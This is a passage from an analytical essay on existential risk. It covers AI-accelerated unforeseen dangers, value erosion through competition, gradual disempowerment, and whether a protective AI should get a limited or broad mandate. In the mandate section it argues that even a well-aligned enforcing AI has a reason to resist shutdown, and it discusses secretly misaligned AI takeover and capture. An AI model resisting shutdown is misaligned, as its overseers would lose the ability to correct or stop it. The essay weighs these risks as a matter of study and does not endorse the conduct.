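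Mirror life suggests that a search can find some dangers decades early, at least where scientists already understand the basic chemistry. Szilard's chain reaction was harder to foresee because it depended on physics that was still new. Searching in advance should therefore shrink the unforeseen category but is unlikely to empty it. Publishing the results in detail would also help the apocalyptic residual find dangerous technologies.

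### What fast AI-driven research changes

Earth's long history doesn't rule out a simple process that could destroy all life, because that process may never have happened by chance. Nielsen points out that chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of even a collection of water molecules. Someone who understands water well can go straight to the dangerous arrangements. AI that greatly improves scientific understanding would make that kind of directed search faster, whether or not anyone intended to find a weapon.

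According to Hadshar, some of the tournament's forecasters expected advanced AI to develop "technologies not currently contemplated". They meant this as a way AI might wipe out humanity, so they would count it as AI risk in their forecasts. If people use an obedient AI to invent the same technology, the risk belongs with the unforeseen dangers.

As a rough illustration, suppose the unforeseen risk grows with the amount of research. If AI doubled the pace of research for a century, Ord's 3.3% estimate would rise to about 6.6%, and the list's share of his summed risk would fall from 18% to 15%. If AI made research ten times faster, the unforeseen risk would be about 29% and the list's share about 8%.

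Those figures probably overstate the effect. Ord gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century, so his estimate may already reflect some of the extra speed. AI would also speed up work on vaccines, sensors and other defences, and could help with the kind of search Ćirković proposes. Laboratory experiments may not speed up as much as calculations.

Fast research probably does raise the risk from unforeseen technologies, most of all in the first years, before defences have caught up. Bostrom notes that international agreements can take decades, while the warning of a disaster could come only hours or days before it. An AI might discover a new weapon in an afternoon, but protecting eight billion people from it could require factories, supplies and the cooperation of many governments.

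## How much could be lost through competition that erodes what people value?

Humanity could avoid every pandemic, nuclear war and hostile AI and still end up with a future worth very little. If groups that give up something valuable grow faster than groups that keep it, the valuable thing becomes rarer and may eventually disappear, even if nobody breaks a law or builds a weapon.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, uses the term "value erosion" for competition that wears away what people value. He worries that developers racing to build AI will neglect safety to stay ahead, and that competitors will also sacrifice other things people care about that slow the competitors down. Global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he fears the spread of countries, companies or independent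 AIs that lock in bad values. He told 80,000 Hours that a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, which must copy it or lose their resources.

Dafoe compares dangers of this kind with the harm that followed from the combustion engine, such as urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change. It is hard to name one person who caused any of these, or a moment when someone could have stepped in. A protective AI that polices a fixed list of technologies would also struggle to prevent value erosion, because there might never be a forbidden act to block.

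### A race between the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where unrestrained competition might lead if it spread into space. He assumed that settlers differ in what they want, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so the first to arrive gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that try to found new colonies. Many of them fail on the way. At the frontier, where nearly every destination is still empty, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is:

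G = seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive the journey

If G is greater than 1, some settlers could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, accept fewer descendants, and still pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would become the new frontier. The process stops only when G at the frontier falls to 1 and nobody can go faster without dying out. By then, all the growth at each stop goes into replacing the ships that fail on the way to the next one.

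The first settlers don't have to want any of this. After enough generations, the people at the front will be those who care most about staying there. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Those trunks matter for estimating the loss because settlers in such a hurry would ignore any resource that takes a long time to exploit, leaving a great deal of matter and starlight for someone else. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders, leaving the interior of each region relatively untouched. Hanson doubted it would stay untouched for long, but said someone would need to build a model to find out.

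The result also depends on how far each ship travels. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make many short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. If the first civilisation instead sent ships directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations, and its original values would have much less time to change.

### A rich world with nobody in it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways the same thing could happen without anyone leaving Earth. Both begin with uploads, which are copies of human minds that run on computers.

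In one scenario, uploads start paying specialists for mental work they used to do themselves. An upload might rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and then one to make decisions about its personal life. Uploads that keep doing their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy might consist of modules connected in whatever way works best. It could contain astonishing technology and enormous wealth but no conscious minds to enjoy them.

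In the other scenario, workers remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. If the most competitive workers are those who do nothing but repetitive labour, then friendship, games, music and love become disadvantages, and competition eliminates them.

People have time for hobbies and the like now, but Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. Human desires evolved in a different environment and no longer maximise the number of descendants. If they did, many more men would want to donate to sperm banks. Children also take many years to grow up, which limits how fast the population can grow. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until people could barely afford to exist, let alone have hobbies.

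Bostrom doubts, for several reasons, that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Much of this display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would prove its abilities with fewer resources than writing a poem would. Some displays are also pure waste, like the ceremonies in which chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth.

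Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He says there is no strong reason to believe that evolution leads to them by default or that it doesn't. He is criticizing people who are confident that progress will continue because it has so far.

Bostrom also considers two possible outcomes for people who live for more than work. They might die out, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's resources shrinks towards zero. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because of everything they could have done with the resources they lost. Someone who cares mainly that the people who exist have good lives might disagree, and any estimate of the loss depends heavily on which view is taken.

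### Which races an agreement can stop

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse: some races leave every competitor worse off than they could have been, and some put good values at an inherent disadvantage.

An arms race is a contest that hurts everyone in it. Each side builds weapons because the other does, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. An agreement can therefore end the race if both sides can trust it. Carlsmith is optimistic about many races of this kind, partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

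An agreement to slow down doesn't help against a competitor who wants the race itself, because that competitor has no reason to accept it. Carlsmith imagines agents, which he calls "locusts", that seek only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would never do that, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips. People could therefore make a deal with that AI to slow down.

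Carlsmith cites Hanson's space race as a race that everyone would prefer to slow down. That fits its early stages, but by the end the settlers at the front have come to value whatever keeps them there, and they may no longer want a deal. An agreement may therefore work only if people make it early enough. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

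These problems would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Carlsmith is confident that machines will eventually outcompete human workers at almost everything, but he doesn't think this determines what happens to human values. Parents who can't fight well can still protect their children by hiring a guard. In the same way, people could own AIs that compete on their behalf and bring back the proceeds. He worries that the owners' values might still put those AIs at a disadvantage.

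### Can good values copy a winning strategy?

The hope that they wouldn't be handicapped rests on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, in a 2019 essay of the same name. He supposes that AIs with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope to end up with at least 99% of the universe.

The argument for this, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, rests on symmetry. If the AIs start with 1% of all resources, the humans can be divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AIs. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AIs, perhaps by copying them, each should end up with as much influence as the AIs, so the AIs would still have about 1%.

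Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. Some groups will refuse to lie, or to win by methods that cause great suffering, and a ruthless rival has no such limits. Humans have fragile bodies to protect. A group that wants its successors to share its values must spend time and effort on checks that a less concerned group can skip. Reckless groups may also move faster than thoughtful ones, even if they would be horrified by their own behaviour on reflection.

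In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its human owner will also defer to the owner's mistakes, which a rival with no owner can exploit. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of it, which leave the AI free to choose a good strategy. But he shared some of the concern, and was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

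Carlsmith admits that his example of agents that seek only growth is slightly unfair to the assumption, because he can choose whichever rival would be hardest to beat. Good values only have to match the competitors that actually appear, and competition may never produce a pure growth-seeker. However, he also thinks there is a steady pull in that direction, since anyone who starts to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over those who want it for something else.

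### Losing influence a little at a time

Value erosion could begin long before anyone settles another star. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, institutions serve people because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture spreads through human minds. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them. Where institutions' incentives already conflict with what people want, they will use AI to pursue those incentives more effectively.

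Losses of human influence in one area would cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and those changes could make it easier to replace more workers. At some point people might have too little influence left to reverse the process. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step may look like a sensible business decision.

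Why gradual disempowerment would happen is less clear if every AI faithfully served a human owner, since owners could see themselves losing influence and tell their AIs to protect it. Carlsmith thinks the remaining worry is best understood as a disadvantage that comes from the owners' values themselves. For example, an owner who tells an AI to keep humans involved in running a company will have a less efficient company than one who doesn't. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is an early form of the competition that Hanson and Bostrom describe. It could also happen because owners fail to coordinate and all regret the result, which an agreement could prevent.

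People who own nothing are in a much weaker position. After the talk, a questioner suggested that markets reward goodness because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to those who can pay. An active market of unconscious machines could meet all their demands and contain nothing that a person would value.

### Reasons to expect less erosion

The strongest practical reason for optimism is that space may favour defenders. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, a commenter argued that anything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever settles a star system first could therefore hold it by using a small part of its resources for defence, unless an attacker was willing to use far more. Growth-seekers could still reach empty systems first, but they couldn't take the ones others had already settled. The commenter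 put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, but conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets.

Good values may also be less of a disadvantage in a race than they seem. A civilisation that wants to create happy lives can settle star systems as quickly as its rivals do and create those lives later. Stars burn for billions of years, so a delay of even a million years would waste very little. This argument works against rivals who want to keep the resources for later, but it is weaker if winning requires burning them.

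Bostrom suggests another way some good might survive. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. If a war over resources broke out, the side that needed allies might offer people with richer lives lasting protection in return for their support. He considers this a wasteful and risky way to get something that people could arrange peacefully.

A highly competitive world might also be less bleak than it sounds. Carlsmith argues that agents who seek only growth would still have to build spaceships, solve new problems and become extremely intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might contain an endless variety of strategies, as nature does. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and doubts that we should count on kindness to the weak. Competition did produce cooperation in human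 evolution, but mostly between creatures of roughly equal power, and humans and advanced AIs would not be equally powerful.

He concludes that such a world might be acceptable but could easily be terrible, which is reason enough not to let competition run freely. There is little evidence either way, because Hanson's model only shows what follows from its assumptions and nobody has seen a civilisation compete for a galaxy. Liberal societies have competed well against dictatorships over the past hundred years, which is somewhat reassuring, but Carlsmith notes that a century is a short record for judging every possible kind of society.

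### What number belongs in the table?

Ord's table has no entry for value erosion. His 2% for other human-made dangers, which includes dystopias, may cover part of it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left out value erosion because a world that has lost everything worthwhile may still have a large population.

The commenter who thought space favours defenders estimated that, if nobody acted to restrain agents that seek only growth, the expected loss would be about 20% of the value of the future. The commenter saw a 20% chance that space does not favour defenders, in which case those agents would take nearly everything.

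That figure doesn't belong in Ord's table without adjustment, because it is conditional on growth-seekers appearing and nobody restraining them. If there were a 50% chance of both, the expected loss would be 10%. The figure also leaves out erosion that happens on Earth before anyone reaches another star. In the same discussion, the commenter put the chance that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay at around 40%. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If it can be triggered, even a small group might be able to ruin the future for everyone, however well defended the others were.

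*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces a broader set of guesses that Christiano published in 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounted for 22 percentage points. Another 9 came from most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The last 15 came from humanity ruining its future in some other way, for example by driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

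A ban on engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons would mainly reduce the 9 points for war and terrorism. Eliminating all 9 would remove only 20% of Christiano's total. If the total excluded futures that go wrong without a takeover or mass death, the same 9 points would make up 29% of it. Including those futures therefore lowers the largest share of the risk that the list could remove by about a third.

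Competition is probably responsible for only some of those 15 points, and Christiano didn't say how much. He warned that his answers changed from day to day, and that he might give a total of 33% one day and 66% another. A commenter whose other estimates were similar to his was more sceptical about this category, and thought the world was so robust that derailing it would take active effort.

### What happens when partial losses count

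Value erosion could take away a tenth of what humanity might have achieved, or half of it. Most risk estimates don't capture such partial losses, because they treat the future as either saved or lost. A future 20% worse than it could have been isn't an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but to someone who wants to maximise the expected value of the future, it may matter as much as a 20% chance of losing everything. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) argue that falling short of a very good future may matter far more than extinction.

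To include such losses, let L be the average fraction of the future's potential value that humanity loses even if it avoids every catastrophe. Then:

expected loss = total risk + (1 − total risk) × L

If the hazards are independent, the risks in Ord's table combine to 17.8%. If L is 20%, the expected loss is 17.8% plus a fifth of the remaining 82.2%, or 34.3%. Blocking engineered pandemics and nuclear war lowers the total risk to 14.9% and the expected loss to 31.9%. The list therefore removes 2.3 of the 34.3 percentage points, or 7% of the expected loss, compared with 16% when partial losses are excluded.

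The share falls because there is now more to lose from causes the list doesn't cover, and because each world saved from a pandemic is worth a fifth less. The table gives the share for other values of L.

| Average loss in futures without a catastrophe (L) | Expected loss before the list | Share the list removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 16% |
| 10% | 26% | 10% |
| 20% | 34% | 7% |
| 50% | 59% | 2.5% |
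| 90% | 92% | 0.3% |

Counting L reduces the list's share of the expected loss most for people who think catastrophes are unlikely. The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction at 1%, and the list covers about 8% of that. If they also believed that L was 20%, the list would remove 0.3% of the expected loss, because almost all of the loss would come from futures in which humanity survives.

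The right value of L depends partly on an ethical question that better forecasts can't settle. If a universe with twice as many happy people is twice as good, losing most of the stars to growth-seekers is nearly as bad as extinction. But L could be close to zero even after such a loss if a few flourishing star systems are almost as good as billions of them.

L also depends on how much of the future is decided this century. Hanson's race would last for millions of years, and later generations may have many chances to restrain it. A loss they could still prevent shouldn't be counted alongside a pandemic that might kill everyone by 2120. Christiano's figures suggest there may be less time, since he thought humanity could make irreversible mistakes within ten years of building powerful AI. The first decisions about who may own AIs, copy minds or claim other star systems could shape everything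 that follows.

### Could a list ban growth for its own sake?

The list of things that a protective AI must prevent could include "agents that seek only growth", but enforcing that ban would be much harder than finding plutonium. A group that wants resources for a good purpose may accumulate them for centuries before using them, which is advisable under the strategy-stealing assumption. Until then, it will behave much like a group that wants only growth. To tell the two apart, the protective AI would have to look inside minds and judge their motives.

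Whoever enforced a ban would also have to decide how much someone could value growth before the ban applied. An audience member pointed out that the first growth-seekers would probably be only half-committed, and Carlsmith agreed that the same problem applies to anyone moving in that direction. Most companies and many governments already value growth, so a ban that included all of them would affect nearly everyone.

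Bostrom calls preventing growth-seekers from emerging a non-starter as the main defence. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and there is no acceptable way to remove them. New growth-seekers could also emerge whenever minds learn, improve themselves or combine in new ways. Stopping that completely might require an unchanging society that allowed no experiments. He would support narrower laws, such as one against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, but only as a supplement.

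He prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives, so that efficient but empty ways of working continue where they are most useful without taking over. He thinks only a singleton could do this, because a country that taxed its most productive activities would fall behind one that didn't. The singleton would have to set taxes for an entire civilisation, which is very different from blocking two kinds of weapon.

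Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least where agents seek only growth. He also makes clear that the restraints could be frightening. They might include enforced limits on reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He compares them to the myth in which Cronus eats his children because of a prophecy that they will overthrow him. The enforcer would need extraordinary foresight, and would have to control competition inside its own ranks as well as outside. Supporters of such controls tend to picture the best version, but they might get stagnation or totalitarian rule.

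A ban on a particular activity would be easier to write. Hanson's race depends on ships that can claim unowned star systems, and a protective AI could stop anyone from launching one until people had agreed on how to divide the systems. Neyman's night watchman would already prevent premature claims to space. The AI would have to act before launch, because Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. A launch ban could delay the race between the stars, but companies, governments and AIs would go on competing on Earth, where Bostrom's uploads could still outsource their mental functions.

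## How much protection does a limited mandate keep compared with a broad one?

A broad mandate would let a protective AI act against unforeseen technologies, rival AIs and ruinous competition as well as pathogens and bombs. If protection had no cost, the broad mandate would clearly be better. But an AI with the power to overrule governments is itself dangerous, and more authority probably makes it more so. A fair comparison therefore subtracts the risk that each mandate creates:

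net protection = risk removed − risk added

The last term should include only the risk that the mandate adds. A secretly misaligned AI capable enough for the job might take over even if no one appointed it. The mandate increases that danger by giving the AI inspectors, weapons and permission to suppress rivals. It also creates a single system that anyone who wants power could try to seize.

### Mistakes and capture

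An AI can follow its instructions and still make terrible mistakes. If it tried to disarm a nuclear power, the government might fire its missiles rather than lose them. Bostrom expects that if nuclear bombs became easy to make and destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would be a grave injustice, but humanity could recover from it.

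Permanent mistakes seem more likely under a broad mandate, because the AI has to judge technologies whose effects nobody knows. For example, Thorstad (2023) notes in *High risk, low reward* that Ord opposes research on asteroid deflection, since people could also use the technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. An AI with a broad mandate would have to choose between that danger and the danger of an impact that nobody could stop. It might also ban research that would have produced a defence against another threat. An AI with a list of two items would face far fewer of these choices.

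A limited mandate does much less to prevent capture, in which a person or group gains control of the AI. The damage they could do depends mainly on the AI's capabilities, and enforcing even a short list requires a very capable AI. Bostrom calls a surveillance system built for emergencies "turnkey totalitarianism", because building one carries a risk even if its builders never intend to turn it on.

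He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before such a system can operate, and letting officials see only the information they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He also points out that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis, in which case the mandate could lower the risk of tyranny.

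### How much surveillance would a short list need?

Policing nuclear weapons mostly means tracking rare materials and inspecting a limited number of sites. For pathogens, Bostrom suggests background checks for laboratory staff, licences for amateur biologists, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine. Most people would hardly notice these rules.

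A limited mandate would not be enough if one person could make a pathogen that killed billions. Bostrom thinks every country would then need continuous surveillance of its people, or something equally reliable. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a recording device, software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

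A short list could require nearly as much surveillance as a long one. The surveillance would be most intrusive if pathogens became very easy to make, which is also when the list would be most valuable. An AI might monitor people without showing the recordings to anyone, but people would have to trust that nobody could change the rule against sharing them.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

The worst outcome of capture would be a world tyranny that never ended. In an excerpt published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China changed course after Mao's death, and Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years. Caplan asks whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether these ended early by accident.

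*Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse in totalitarian regimes. A captured protective AI could reduce all three risks, because no foreign enemy would be strong enough to defeat it, it could detect resistance early, and it would not grow old.

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) examines this danger at length. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If the chance is the same in every century, that is about 0.5% per century. His estimate covers all causes, so it doesn't show how much a protective AI would add to the danger, but it gives a starting point for judging how large an increase would matter.

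Liberals have other objections to a world authority. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere to go, and that voters would know even less about what it was doing than about what national governments do. A limited mandate partly answers the first objection. Countries could still have different laws on everything except the listed technologies, so people could leave a badly governed country. Under a broad mandate, the AI could overrule any of those laws if it thought they endangered humanity.

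Some liberal critics of Bostrom argue that a world authority would itself raise existential risk. They say it would have to stay in power to prevent catastrophes, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and hold back any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from building a new one.

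This argument is strongest against an authority run by people with careers and supporters to protect. A well-aligned AI may not want power for its own sake, but it can't enforce a ban if someone switches it off, so it still has a reason to resist shutdown. A mandate that expired on a fixed date would weaken that reason.

### How dangerous can the AI be?

The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations, not forecasts. They show what follows from other people's estimates and some simple assumptions.

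On Ord's figures, blocking the listed hazards lowers total risk by 2.9 percentage points over a century. A limited mandate is therefore worth having only if it adds less than 2.9 points of risk, or about 1 in 34. On the superforecasters' figures for extinction, blocking the hazards removes at most 0.084 points, so the mandate would have to add less than about 1 in 1,200.

Suppose, generously, that a broad mandate removes all the existential risk that a limited one leaves. On Ord's figures, that unlisted risk is 14.9%, so the limited mandate is the better choice only if the broad one adds at least 15 percentage points more danger than the limited one does. On the superforecasters' figures, 0.9 points would be enough.

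Neither AI would enforce its mandate perfectly. If a protective AI prevents only a fraction *e* of the listed risk, then:

limited mandate is worth having if: risk added < *e* × risk the list would remove

The table shows how imperfect performance changes the limits.

| | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Domain experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most danger a limited mandate can add and still be worth having | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 68 |
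| The same, if the AI prevents half of the listed risk | 1 in 69 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 135 |
| Extra danger that makes a perfect broad mandate worse than a limited one | 14.9 points | 0.92 points | 4.5 points |
| The same, if the broad mandate removes half of the unlisted risk | 7.5 points | 0.46 points | 2.3 points |

For pathogens, preventing even half of the risk could be difficult. If the AI stopped 99% of attempts to release a deadly organism, and people made a hundred attempts, it would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. A few failures might not matter if most attempts involved ordinary diseases, but a single release could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe if the organism was as bad as Ord fears.

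On Ord's numbers, a limited mandate would have to make lasting world tyranny nearly seven times as likely as Caplan estimated to cancel the list's benefit, assuming tyranny was the only danger it added. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, an increase of about a sixth over Caplan's estimate would be enough. The second comparison understates the list's benefit, because it counts a tyranny that leaves most people alive as a harm but counts only extinction among the risks the list covers. If 5% of catastrophes short of extinction led to permanent collapse, and the superforecasters' figures included those, the list would cover a risk of 0.32%, and the limit on added tyranny risk would be about 1 in 310.

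Someone who accepts the superforecasters' low estimates should require an AI to be extraordinarily safe before giving it any mandate. Someone who accepts Ord's higher estimates has more reason to risk giving an AI a mandate, and more reason to prefer a broad one, since most of the risk in his table comes from sources that aren't on the list.

But it is very generous to assume that a broad mandate would remove all the unlisted risk. No AI could be sure of foreseeing every accident, and preventing value erosion could mean controlling much of the economy. On Ord's figures, if the broad mandate removed only a tenth of the unlisted risk, 1.5 points of extra danger would cancel its advantage. An AI trusted to overrule any government on any subject could easily add that much.

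### What happens over ten centuries

A protective AI might stay in place for much longer than a hundred years. If Ord's risks recurred unchanged every century, blocking the listed hazards throughout would raise humanity's chance of getting through ten centuries from 14% to 20%. *The time of perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, calculates that Ord's 1 in 6 risk, repeated every century for 1,000 years, gives an 84% chance of catastrophe, close to the 86% implied here without a list.

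Dangers from the AI itself could also recur, because each generation of officials would have a new chance to capture it. If a limited mandate carried an independent risk of 2% per century, the chance of surviving all ten centuries would be 16%, so most of the benefit would disappear. A broad mandate that removed every other risk but carried its own 5% risk per century would give a 60% chance.

A danger that arises only when people switch the AI on, such as hidden misalignment, matters much less over a long period. Suppose a broad mandate had a 50% chance of ending in disaster on its first day and was perfectly safe afterwards. It would still give humanity a better chance over ten centuries than a harmless limited mandate, 50% compared with 20%. Most people alive today would refuse that gamble, and with good reason, because the calculation assumes that nobody finds better protection in a thousand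 years.

### Risks that persist and risks that pass

The assumption that every risk recurs is doubtful. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as humanity stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. The longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely one is to hit. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Once people have built very capable AI and survived the change, much of the danger may be over. The total danger doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes.

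Nuclear war looks like a state risk, since it can happen in any year that countries have the weapons. Engineered pandemics are similar once the necessary knowledge is widespread. The short list may therefore cover lasting dangers, while the largest danger it leaves out may be temporary. The table shows how much that would matter over ten centuries, using Ord's figures and assuming that the AI enforces the list perfectly and safely.

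| Unlisted risks that occur only in the first century | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 20% |
| AI | 36% | 51% |
| AI, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers | 59% | 83% |

The list raises humanity's chances by 25 percentage points in the last row, compared with six in the first. The same ban is much more valuable when people who escape a pandemic don't then face an equally serious danger from something else.

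A limited mandate that let people keep building more capable AI systems could turn AI risk from a single step risk into a series of them with no obvious end.

### Why background risk matters so much

Thorstad has made the most careful argument that removing one risk achieves little while others stay high. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* assumes that every century of human life is equally valuable and that the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in each. The expected number of centuries still to come is then:

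(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

A constant risk of 20% per century gives an expected future of four centuries, and a risk of 0.1% gives almost a thousand. In this model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries alone, adds exactly *f* centuries to the expected future, however high the risk was to begin with. Removing all of this century's risk would guarantee humanity one more century before it faced the same danger again.

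If we treat Ord's risks as risks of extinction, as Thorstad's model does, blocking the listed hazards for one century removes 16% of the risk, so the benefit is worth about 16 years of human life at its present value. Blocking them permanently would lengthen humanity's expected future from 4.6 centuries to 5.7. That is a large benefit by ordinary standards, but far less than the millions of years people often have in mind when they talk about saving humanity's future.

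If AI, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers had already passed, leaving only small unlisted risks, the same permanent list would raise the expected future from 26 centuries to about 454. It would block the same hazards as before but be worth hundreds of times as much, because so little else would threaten the people it saves.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on pandemics. They imagined a $250 billion programme that would reduce biological risk by 1%. Using their highest estimates of that risk, they calculated that the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. They did not model other threats to the same people.

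Thorstad assumes a population of ten billion, a total risk *r* per century and a biological risk *b*. The programme then saves approximately:

10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ *r*² years of life

The total risk appears twice because it limits both how long humanity can expect to last and how many future centuries benefit from the reduction. The cost rises to between $50 and $200 per year of life with *r* at 20%, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme reduces the risk only in the present century. Thorstad's rough benchmark for the best global health work is $100 per year of life.

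Reducing risk for thousands of years also requires every generation to do its part, and Thorstad points out that nobody can punish descendants who don't. A permanent AI could solve this problem, since it wouldn't depend on each generation renewing its commitment. But it would bind people who had no say in the arrangement, and Thorstad asks whether there are ethical limits on doing that. A fixed list would bind them much less than a broad mandate would.

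### Could the danger be temporary?

Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying high. The main alternative is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that humanity faces a few dangerous centuries and will be very safe if it survives them. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if that risk is 20%. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the benefit is worth 16 centuries of human life when the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century when it lasts twenty.

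Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend, the person should spend a great deal on staying alive. If it will last all year, survival is so unlikely that the person should mostly try to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and there will be much more of it. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the dangers people worry about most come from technology. Countries also have little incentive to pay for safety that mostly benefits others.

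*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of ever reaching near-zero risk. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low chance that humans will survive for a billion years. The objection is strong because a small chance of a very long future can dominate the average. If there were a one in ten chance that only the small unlisted risks remained, and Ord's risks otherwise continued forever, a permanent list would be worth about 44 centuries on average, compared with 1.1 if those risks were certain to continue.

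The objection supports the list only if something else ends the unlisted dangers, as a broad protective AI might. Thorstad mentions that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks, but he sets the question aside as too complicated for his paper. His argument therefore seriously challenges a permanent limited mandate but leaves open whether a broad one could work.

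A temporary limited mandate could still be useful as part of a larger plan. It could keep pandemics and nuclear war from destroying humanity while people made AI safe and built defences against other dangers. Its value would then depend mostly on how well they used the time.

### How a fixed list falls behind

Even if a fixed list covers most of the danger when people write it, new technologies will reduce its share. As a simple model, suppose the listed hazards carry the same risk *L* in every century, other known hazards carry *U*, and each century after the first brings new hazards that add *a* and never go away. In century *n*, the list covers:

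*L* ÷ (*L* + *U* + (*n* − 1) × *a*)

In Ord's table, *L* is 3.4 percentage points and *U* is 15.6. The middle column below uses his estimate for unforeseen dangers this century, 3.3 points, as *a*. The last column assumes that AI risk disappears after the first century.

| Century | Share covered if AI risk continues | Share covered if AI risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18% | 18% |
| 2nd | 15% | 28% |
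| 5th | 11% | 15% |
| 10th | 7% | 9% |

If AI risk passes, the list covers more in the second century than in the first, but new hazards eventually outweigh that improvement.

The decline could be slower. Bostrom points out that a vulnerability closes when people can afford protection against it, so some new hazards would fade. But better vaccines and air filters would also make pandemics less dangerous, so the list would cover even less of the total risk. Discovery might also speed up, particularly if AI does most of the research. Bostrom warns that targeted measures might protect us only temporarily.

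If people added each century's new hazards to the list at the start of the next, and the AI could police them all, the list would cover 68% of the risk in the tenth century, compared with 7% without updates, even if AI risk continued and stayed off the list. The 68% figure is optimistic because some hazards have no device to ban and others might cause a catastrophe before anyone added them.

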